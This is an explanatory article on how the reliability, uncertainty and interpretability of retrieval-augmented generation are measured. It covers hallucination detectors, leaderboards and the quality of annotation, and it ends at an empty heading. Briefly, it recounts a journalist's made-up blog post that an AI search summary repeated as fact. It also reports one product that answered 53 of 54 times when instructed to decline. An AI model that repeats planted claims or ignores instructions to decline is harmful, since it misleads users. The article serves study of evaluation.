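# Why no accepted benchmark yet measures the reliability, uncertainty and interpretability of retrieval-augmented generation

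## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what would make its answers trustworthy?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of getting a language model to answer from documents. A RAG system searches a collection of texts for passages that look relevant to a question, then gives the model the question and those passages. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, work roughly this way, and so do many chatbots that organisations use to answer questions from their own files. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues.

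Retrieval gives a model information it didn't learn in training. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone, stops growing when training ends and never covered a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training is expensive, and customers without access to the model's weights can't do it at all, whereas anyone can add a document to the collection the model retrieves from.

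Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 on 1,000 short factual questions, each asked three times with reasoning mode off. The model got 28.6% right from parametric knowledge alone and 94.8% right with OpenAI's document search and a collection of 1,000 web pages, one for each question. The setting was generous, since 982 of the pages contained the answer. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model took it from the documents.

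### From documents to an answer

Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into chunks, often a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a little overlap. Drawing on three systems they had built, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that very small chunks leave some questions unanswerable and very long ones add noise to the answer. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index is a database that stores these vectors alongside the text.

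When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it first, for instance to fill in what "it" refers to in a chat. It then computes a vector for the question and looks for the chunks that lie closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector, d is a chunk's vector, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Some systems instead use BM25, an older method that matches exact words. It is still competitive, and Tang and colleagues cite a study in which it beat three popular vector-based retrievers.

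The system keeps the k best chunks, where the designer picks k. It may re-rank them and cut some to save space before placing the rest in the model's prompt. These passages are the retrieved context. The model writes its answer from the question, the retrieved context and its parametric knowledge, which nothing in the pipeline switches off.

In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps. In agentic RAG, as Tang and colleagues describe it, the model decides during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often. The stages are the same, but two runs on the same question can retrieve different passages, which complicates scoring.

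### One question and four faults

Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. Google's AI Overviews gave the year as 1987. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes the error. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

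Outsiders can't see what text Google's model worked from, so they can only guess at what caused that error. But suppose the question goes through the pipeline above.

The *Gleaner* report may never reach the model. Barnett and colleagues distinguish three causes: the collection lacks the passage, the retriever ranks it below the cutoff, or a trimming step drops it. The user can't tell these apart, but an engineer would have to repair a different part in each case. In all three, the system should answer "I don't know."

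The retrieved passage can also be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested this by publishing a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. Retrieval found a relevant page and the model reproduced its content accurately, but the answer was false because the page was false.

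A third possibility is that the model receives the right passage but doesn't use it. Barnett and colleagues saw this mostly when the context held too much noise or contradictory information. In one case, Google's AI Overview was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

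Finally, the model may invent a claim. It might correctly give 1986 and then name a minister who cut the ribbon, although no passage mentions a ribbon-cutting or a minister. This is probably the hardest fault for a reader to catch, because the part of the answer they asked for is correct.

### Faithful is not the same as true

An answer is faithful when the retrieved context supports its claims, and factually correct when those claims are true, whatever the context contains. An answer to the museum question can be faithful, correct, both or neither. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a paper on climate questions, defines faithfulness strictly, requiring that the answer contain nothing that contradicts the retrieved passages or is absent from them.

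| | Factually correct (1986) | Factually wrong (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The context holds the *Gleaner* report, and the answer repeats its date. | The context holds only a page with the wrong year, and the answer repeats it. |
| **Unfaithful** | The context holds only undated photos, and the model supplies 1986 from parametric knowledge. | The context holds the *Gleaner* report, and the model answers 1987 anyway. |

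People disagree about whether it matters if an answer is true but unfaithful, meaning that the retrieved documents don't support it. A tourist has no reason to mind, but a hospital that bought the system to answer from its own guidelines does, because the same behaviour will produce a made-up answer wherever what the model learned in training is wrong.

Do Rosario and colleagues were able to test whether three products would decline to answer when the source lacked the answer. For 18 of their 1,000 questions, the page they had collected turned out not to contain it. Each product was asked these questions in three rounds, for a total of 54 attempts. Google's product, running gemini-3-flash-preview, answered 53 times even though it had been instructed to decline in such cases. Of those answers, 33 were factually correct, and an ordinary accuracy score would count them as successes even though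 the product should have declined. OpenAI's product, running gpt-5.4, answered 12 times and was right in 6. CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 9 times and was right in 6. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample, though a gap between 53 and 9 is hard to attribute to sample size.

The same split appears in a much larger sample. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports on 1,609 overviews from the period when Gemini 3 powered them. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each overview was correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited pages supported it. About 91% were correct, but that includes 52% that contained at least one unsupported claim, leaving only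 39% that were correct with every claim supported. Because support was judged for every claim in the overview and correctness only for the answer to the question, one unsupported detail was enough to disqualify a correct answer. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini had read only the text fragments the overview cited.

On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across model versions, correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Tracking accuracy alone would have missed this decline.

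Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Do Rosario and colleagues use "factual hallucination" to mean a wrong answer, while Webb uses "hallucination" to mean a claim that the model's input doesn't support. If a model correctly answers "1986" from parametric knowledge, without support in its input, that is a hallucination under Webb's definition but not under Do Rosario and colleagues'. From here on, "hallucination" means a claim that the retrieved context contradicts or does not support.

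### Reliability, uncertainty and interpretability

A reader wants an answer to be correct. It would also help to know how much to rely on it and where it came from.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. For a RAG answer, this means being faithful and factually correct, and staying so when someone rewords the question or the retriever returns a useless passage.

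Uncertainty is how likely the answer is to be wrong. A system's reported confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Interpretability is whether a person can tell why the system gave a particular answer, which for RAG mostly means knowing which passages the answer came from. NIST separates this from explainability, which concerns how the system reached its output. By contrast, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists explainability but not interpretability, and treats uncertainty as part of reliability.

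Uncertainty should be treated separately from reliability and interpretability because an answer can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a system answers 1986 however anyone phrases the museum question, but shows no source and no confidence. It is reliable but has neither of the other two properties. Another system answers "1987, 50% sure", and half of all the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Its confidence is calibrated, but this answer is wrong and the reader can't see where it came from. A third is certain of 1987 and highlights the sentence that produced the year. Its answer is wrong and overconfident, but the reader can find the mistake. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, describes a benchmark called URAG on which higher accuracy normally goes with lower uncertainty. Retrieval noise, meaning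 irrelevant, unhelpful or false passages, can break that link, so that systems give wrong answers confidently.

Asking users whether they trust an answer is no substitute for measuring any of this. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of them deliberately weaker. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. After they saw an explanation, such as a list of supporting passages or a note on what an answer left out, the figure rose to 165, but the researchers had ensured that every explanation was truthful, including a notice that the weaker answer had no traceable source. Many workers still preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

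### What it takes for a benchmark to be accepted

A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the share of claims that the passages support. A dataset supplies the questions, reference answers and, for RAG, usually documents that the metric is run on. A benchmark combines the two for a particular task so that different people can compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) and *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) both build on an older definition. As quoted in *BetterBench*, it requires a benchmark to be "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework", which, read strictly, excludes a test that only its makers run.

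HZN, Croatia's standards body, defines a formal standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. According to NIST, one purpose of AI standards is to establish agreement on concepts and terminology. A benchmark can gain acceptance without a formal standard. SimpleQA, the question set that OpenAI built and Oumi used, is accepted because many people run it.

No authority has defined when a benchmark counts as accepted. Four tests drawn from the literature on benchmark quality seem a fair standard.

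The field should agree on what the benchmark's terms mean. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. RAG has the same problem, because "hallucination" is used with two different meanings.

A benchmark should also come with evidence that its scores measure what they are meant to measure, a property known as construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered such evidence. It matters here since a score meant to reflect how well a system uses documents can rise because the model already had the facts, as with the 33 lucky answers from Google's product.

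Developers who did not create the benchmark should also use it regularly. Ni and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that RAG robustness had no widely used benchmark, but their reading stopped at October 2024, so the claim needs checking against current benchmarks. Use alone is weak evidence of quality. SimpleQA is popular but contains wrong reference answers, which is partly why Google objected to Oumi's results.

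Last, a benchmark needs maintenance. Reuel and colleagues, who scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, argue that even a well-designed one stops being useful without it. Code breaks, models approach the maximum score, and test questions leak into training data. With RAG, documents also go out of date and system designs change. A test that gives every model the same fixed passages can still measure how well the model reads them, but not whether an agent was right to search again.

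## How is a hallucination counted when an answer should rest on retrieved text?

Most tests of faithfulness do hold the passages fixed, so the tester starts with a question, the retrieved context and an answer.

Testers usually split the answer into claims, compare each claim with the retrieved passages, label it supported, contradicted or not found, and combine the labels into a score. Each step involves a choice, so two testers who read the passages the same way can still report very different scores.

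### Checking an answer claim by claim

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that follows this procedure closely. The idea comes from software testing, where a program's output often has no single correct value to compare it with. Two good answers to the same question can also look quite different, so RT4CHART tries to trace each claim in an answer back to sentences in the context instead of comparing the answer with a reference.

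Their example is a customer asking about the rules for a free trial. The context has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may ask for one extension of seven days.

Slightly reworded, the model's answer is that all users qualify, no verification is needed, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can extend it once by seven days, and the trial includes priority email support.

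A language model splits this answer into five claims. The model receives only the answer, so the context can't influence how it words the claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself and keep any negations, quantities and dates from the answer. For example, dropping the "not" from the claim about verification would turn a false claim into a true one.

A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) then checks each claim locally, comparing it with short, overlapping windows of the context. Yu and colleagues argue that a judge reading a long context in one pass can miss subtle contradictions. The windows here hold two sentences each, while those in the main experiments held 25 and overlapped by 10. The claim's local label is "contradicted" if any window contradicts it, "supported" if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it, and "not found" otherwise.

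In the global check, the judge compares each claim with the whole context and assigns the final label. If the local label was "supported" or "contradicted", the judge gets a pointer to the relevant window but has to find the evidence again in the full text. For a "not found" claim, it searches the full text without a pointer.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Local label | Final label |
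|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All users qualify | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 2. Verification is not necessary | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 3. The trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 4. Verified new users can extend it once by seven days | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
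| 5. It includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Claim 4 needs a global check because no single window holds all the evidence for it. The rules on who qualifies are in sentences 1 and 2, and the length of the extension is in sentence 4.

RT4CHART then labels the whole answer. One contradicted claim makes the answer "contradicted". Failing that, one "not found" claim makes it "not found", and only an answer whose claims all have support counts as supported. If yᵢ is the final label of claim i, then:

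hallucinated = 1 if any yᵢ ≠ supported, and 0 otherwise

The free-trial answer therefore comes out as contradicted.

Letting one contradiction outweigh any amount of support causes problems when the passages disagree. The Wikipedia page on the Bob Marley museum gave both 1986 and 1987 as the opening year. If those dates were in different windows, an answer of 1986 could get the local label "contradicted" even though the page also supports it. The global check can reverse that label, but Yu and colleagues found that RT4CHART still sometimes flags faithful answers when the context contradicts itself. The right label in such a case isn't obvious.

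The tests of RT4CHART used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. On 408 answers from RAGTruth++, a dataset in which people had marked the unsupported text, RT4CHART found 71.8% of the hallucinated answers (its recall), and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated (its precision). Without the global check, recall fell to 65.5%. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, removing the global check did not change F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

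Yu and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to mark the unsupported text directly. It came close to the full procedure at identifying hallucinated answers, with an F1 of 0.727 against 0.776, but was far worse at locating the unsupported text within an answer, scoring 0.081 against 0.404. Splitting and checking claims seems to be most useful for showing where an answer goes wrong.

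### One answer, several scores

Two of the five claims in the free-trial answer are supported. A claim-level average divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, which gives 40%. An answer-level verdict gives zero, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. A span-level measure is based on stretches of text, and its result depends on how much text the annotator marks.

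| Way of counting | Result for the free-trial answer |
|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Answer-level verdict | Fail |
| Words left unmarked, if the annotator marks each bad claim in full | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Words left unmarked, if the annotator marks only "All", "not" and "priority email support" | 23 of 28 (82%) |

Researchers mostly use spans to grade detectors, comparing the text a detector flags with the text people marked. RT4CHART's evaluation does this character by character. Suppose people marked only the five offending words above. A detector that flags the three bad claims in full catches all five, but people marked only 5 of the 12 words it flags, so its F1 is 59%. A detector that flags the whole sentence also catches all five, but its F1 is 30%. Yu and colleagues think this partly explains their own modest span scores, since RT4CHART often flags whole sentences.

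Answer length also affects the scores. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes an answer-level test 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. The expected claim-level average is 95% for both, but padding can raise that average. Adding five harmless, supported claims to the free-trial answer would raise its score from 40% to 70% without correcting any of the unsupported ones.

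An answer can also be split into claims in more than one way. Claim 4 could be three claims: that verified new users can have an extension, that they can have only one, and that it lasts seven days. The same answer would then have four supported claims out of seven, or 57%. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a real case in which their software left two facts in one claim: that a woman was arrested on March 26 and that she could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date, and their checking model gave the whole claim a support probability of 0.00.

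Some researchers check smaller items instead of claims. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pick out names, numbers and noun phrases and look for evidence for each in the retrieved context. They then make small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence or stripping punctuation, to see whether the match still holds. The riskiest item determines the score for the whole answer. This method suits wrong dates and invented names, but a reversal such as "verification is not necessary" is probably harder to catch, because the word "verification" appears in the passage.

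Which count to use depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to show an answer to a patient will want the answer-level verdict. An engineer checking whether a change to the retriever made answers slightly better will learn more from the claim-level average, because an answer that goes from three unsupported claims to one still fails the answer-level verdict.

### When a true claim counts as a hallucination

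RT4CHART accepts only the retrieved context as evidence, so a true claim that the context doesn't contain counts against the answer. Some other schemes are only slightly more lenient, because their labels for sentences that need no support cover very little in practice.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of RAG answers in which people labelled every sentence "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary". Sentences labelled "Supplementary" count as faithful, but the guidelines reserve this label for text unrelated to the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

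A true fact that is missing from the article gets the label "Not Mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. In one example from the guidelines, an article about *Toy Story 5* refers to "Docter", and the answer calls him Pete Docter, Pixar's Chief Creative Officer. That sentence gets "Not Mentioned" even though he does hold the job. In another example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg has three sentences. The passage supports the first two, but it doesn't include the third's figure of over 50,000 casualties. The whole answer is unfaithful because the strictest label decides.

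FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, has no "supplementary" label. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for its judge models, where the nearest equivalent is a label for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. So all three schemes treat a true but unsupported fact as a failure.

They differ more over background knowledge. TRIVIA+ annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. The FACTS instructions that contain the exempt label allow outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". If a passage mentions that a patient took ibuprofen and the answer says the patient took an anti-inflammatory drug, a TRIVIA+ annotator could look up ibuprofen and accept the claim. A judge following RT4CHART's definition to the letter would have to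 label the claim "not found". Under the FACTS instructions, the label would depend on whether the judge thought it trivial that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory.

Even with the definition fixed, the number of hallucinations counted depends on the chosen cutoff. Mulakkayala and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, estimate the probability that the source supported each of 6,921 claims. Human annotators had marked unsupported text in 1,206 of them. With the same claims and model, flagging claims with a probability below 0.10 gave 2,050 hallucinated claims, and flagging those below 0.90 gave 3,315.

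### What the main tools take in, and what they miss

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text implies another. For RAG, the first text is the context and the second is a claim or the entire answer. Yu and colleagues used HHEM, a scoring model from the RAG software company Vectara, in this way. They gave it the full context and the full answer, and it returned one number between 0 and 1.

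A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the problem is, and one invented detail in a long, mostly accurate answer may barely change it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, every answer HHEM flagged in the set of 408 was hallucinated, but it found only 27% of the hallucinated answers in that set and 61% in the larger one. Jacovi and colleagues write that specialised classifiers are often limited to short texts or can't do the reasoning that some claims require.

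LettuceDetect is a detector that labels the individual tokens of an answer. It was trained on RAGTruth, the dataset of human-marked RAG answers from which both of Yu and colleagues' test sets derive. It highlights suspicious words but doesn't point to the passage that contradicts them. In the set of 408 answers, 92% of its flags were right, but it found only 23% of the hallucinated answers. This low detection rate may be partly due to its training data, since later annotators found many unsupported passages that the original annotators had left unmarked.

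MiniCheck checks whether one document supports one claim. It therefore needs another program to split the answer into claims first, and any mistakes in that step carry over into its results. A claim that draws on two documents can also fail if the tester checks it against each document separately.

The best-known RAG scoring tools use language models as judges. RAGAS, from 2023, prompts a language model to list the statements in an answer and decide whether each follows from the context. Its faithfulness score is the share of statements that do. The method is easy to run because it needs no reference answer, but it treats a true claim missing from the context the same as a false one.

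ARES, also from 2023, trains small judge models on artificial questions and answers generated from the user's documents. It then uses a modest set of human labels to correct the judges' average and put a confidence interval around it. This gives a better estimate for the system as a whole but doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

The choice of judge can matter more than any of these design differences. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three open models judge the same 916 answers, which the researchers' software had already tried to repair. Qwen-2.5-32B flagged hallucinations in 65.2% of them and Gemma-2-27B in 97.7%.

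Almost all of these tools accept a false answer if the retrieved text supports it. If Google's model had the false hot-dog-eating post in its context, its answer would pass every check described so far. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should not penalise an answer that is clearly wrong if the article supports it. The problem follows from the definition of faithfulness, so a better judge wouldn't fix it.

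RAGChecker, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, is a partial exception because it also uses a reference answer. It compares the claims in the system's answer with the retrieved passages and the reference. A wrong claim that came from a passage counts towards "noise sensitivity", a true claim that no passage supports counts as "self-knowledge", and only a claim that is both wrong and unsupported counts as a "hallucination". That last definition is narrower than the one used here. RAGChecker also needs a correct and complete written answer for every question, which a company testing a system on thousands of its own files may not have.

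### FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard

Two public leaderboards rank models on faithfulness to a supplied text. Their most recent detailed accounts, from late 2025, show how the counting rules work in practice but don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, about half of them private to make cheating harder. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request, such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. A response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or doesn't properly address the request. Without the second condition, a model could score well by being vague. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company had faced challenges, which is faithful to the document but unhelpful. In the benchmark's first version, the second condition lowered scores by 1 to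 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

Jacovi and colleagues published that version in January 2025. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental got the best score, 83.6%. Judges scored their own responses about 3 points higher on average, so the benchmark uses judges from more than one company.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with slightly different instructions. On December 9, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the wider suite that contains it, and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs the tests. Out of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). OpenAI's o4 mini came last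 at 29.3%. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest overall FACTS score, which averages grounding with tests of image questions, parametric knowledge and web search.

No model appears in both lists, and the judging got stricter, so the fall in the top score does not show that models became less faithful during 2025. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Under the old instructions, GPT-5 passed 93% of the responses that people considered grounded, but their figures imply that it also passed about 72% of the ungrounded ones. Under the new instructions, it passed 73% of the grounded responses and about 32% of the ungrounded ones. Because the new judge passes far fewer ungrounded responses but also fails many more grounded ones, the absolute scores mean little unless the judge and its instructions are specified.

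In Vectara's simpler test, a model summarises an article, HHEM scores the summary, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* was still using HHEM-2.1 and the older dataset in August 2025. By then, according to Vectara, the top models had similar scores. Vectara introduced a harder version in an undated post written just after Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025. It expanded the dataset from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance.

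Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate among the results in that post, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles each model summarised. On FACTS Grounding, a refusal would normally count as a failure because it doesn't address the request.

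Vectara also hosts a leaderboard that uses another method, FaithJudge, which gives a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o. These rates can't be compared directly with the HHEM rates, which come from a different test.

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the prompts on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% of the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. Both figures are correct, because the tests differ. FACTS has more varied tasks, counts unhelpful responses as failures and uses judges that check for any ungrounded claim, whereas Vectara's HHEM model gives each summary a single score.

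## How reliable are the labels and judges behind hallucination scores?

Both leaderboards ultimately depend on human labels. Google's researchers picked the FACTS judges by comparing their verdicts with human ratings. Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). If the people who labelled RAGTruth overlooked some hallucinations, a detector trained on their labels will probably overlook similar ones, and its scores will still look good.

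### What RAGTruth's annotators marked and missed

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from six 2023 models to the same 2,965 prompts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Some prompts were everyday questions with three web passages each, some were requests to summarize a news article, and the rest were requests to describe a restaurant or bar based on structured data and customer reviews from Yelp.

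Two annotators read each answer and marked the exact words that the source contradicted or didn't support. For example, one passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures came between weeks 24 and 30. A model said the best pictures came between weeks 20 and 32, and the annotators marked that phrase as an evident conflict. The other categories were subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. The two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but their agreement on the exact text was 78.8%. A third person reviewed the answers on which they differed considerably.

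Overall, 43.1% of the answers were labelled as containing hallucinations, but the rate was 29.1% for the everyday questions and 68.6% for the Yelp restaurant descriptions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may therefore correlate with the label. A detector could score well by recognising a restaurant description, without finding any errors.

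Hallucination rates differ even more between models than between tasks. In the question-answering part, annotators found hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of those from the smallest Llama 2. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to detect hallucinations by measuring how closely an answer's sentences resemble the retrieved passages. Faithful answers scored higher on average than hallucinated ones for the Llama 2 models, as Shen expected, but lower for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages. The differences were small, though, and at a rate of 4.4%, Shen's test data would contain only about six hallucinated GPT-4 answers.

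RAGTruth is still hard to replace. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public RAG dataset in which people labelled hallucinations in enough detail to score a detector token by token. Jia and colleagues also used it to test their method this year.

Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) re-annotates 408 of the RAGTruth answers. The original annotators had marked 86 stretches of text in them as hallucinated, and the new ones marked 865. The new annotators didn't necessarily find ten times as many mistakes, because one annotator may mark a bad sentence as a single stretch and another may divide it into three.

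Yu and colleagues, who built the RT4CHART detector, then revised the labels for 2,675 answers and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model judged each answer, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 answers where its judgement differed from the original label. The revised set has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases and 3.1 times as many marked stretches of text as the original. In 676 answers, the researchers found hallucinations where the original annotators had marked nothing.

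Many of the missed errors are small but clear. One article described an illness that affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but a model wrote in its summary that it affected 100 passengers and 5 crew. In another case, the plaintiff was "Joe Doe" in the source, but the model wrote "John Doe", presumably because that is the usual placeholder name.

The new count calls for some caution because the two reviewers knew they were looking at disputed cases and used the new labels to test their own detector. They also left the labels on the other answers unchanged, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked. Such errors may be few, since the researchers checked 70 of these answers and considered more than 98% of the labels correct.

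Missing labels lower the score of a good detector. Suppose that 42 of 100 answers contain a hallucination but the annotators noticed only 25, which is the ratio in RAGTruth-Enhance. A perfect detector flags all 42 and nothing else, with this result:

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags the answer** | 25 | 17 |
| **Detector doesn't flag it** | 0 | 58 |

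A perfect detector would flag the 17 hallucinations that the annotators missed, and the tester would count them as false alarms. The detector's measured precision would therefore be 60%, and its F1 would be 75%. A worse detector that missed the same 17 would get 100% on both.

Bad labels have changed real rankings too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares ten fact-checking models before and after correcting labels and removing ambiguous examples. Four models with similar scores changed places: OpenAI's o1, two models derived from DeepSeek's R1, and MiniCheck.

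### TRIVIA+ and the trouble with made-to-order errors

Chen and colleagues, who published TRIVIA+ in July 2026, list seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally, instead of on request
- test labels that people have verified
- long contexts, as in real RAG systems
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- both contradicted and unsupported claims
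- answers from several models
- several subject areas

Chen and colleagues found that none of 23 earlier benchmarks had all seven properties. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because one of the seven is training labels with realistic mistakes, which few other benchmarks supply. These labels are for testing whether a detector can learn from imperfect data. Chen and colleagues judged that RAGTruth and a much smaller set, Dolly (NC), have the other six properties, although the contexts in both are shorter than the longest ones in TRIVIA+.

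Whether a benchmark's hallucinations are natural seems to affect detector scores most. HaluEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write deliberately wrong answers for its question-answering part. Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B detector separately on each of three benchmarks. It reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 67.1% on RAGTruth's questions and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. The best detector on TRIVIA+ got 69.4%. These figures are a little generous because, for some detectors, including this one, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the test data.

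HaluEval's contexts are also much shorter, which could explain part of the gap, but the Mistral detector still reached only 72.5% on TRIVIA+ answers with contexts under 1,000 characters. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the errors themselves. Wrong answers that a model writes deliberately seem to contain patterns a detector can learn, and a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence of how well the detector would do on ordinary mistakes.

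Labelling natural errors is difficult. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds. Afterwards, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first stage of labelling, two people therefore read each sentence. If there was no clear majority, the researchers added two more, and then another two if necessary. They later dropped the weakest annotators and had three people label each remaining answer.

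If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. Real annotators probably get the same hard cases wrong, so the benefit may be smaller, though dropping the weakest annotators should help. Some of the final labels must still be wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that detectors have plenty of room to improve, but even a perfect detector would score below 100% on these labels.

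TRIVIA+ also can't show how often models hallucinate in normal use. Annotators found 35% of its 3,224 answers unfaithful, but the researchers had selected questions likely to cause errors. They first put questions to an unnamed large commercial model from 2024 and kept those where its answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the remaining questions. Selecting questions this way makes good use of the annotators' time, but it may leave out subtle errors, such as an answer that matches the reference except for one date. Detectors did about equally well at different levels of word overlap, so the selection doesn't seem to have made the errors easier to find.

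### How closely judge models agree with people

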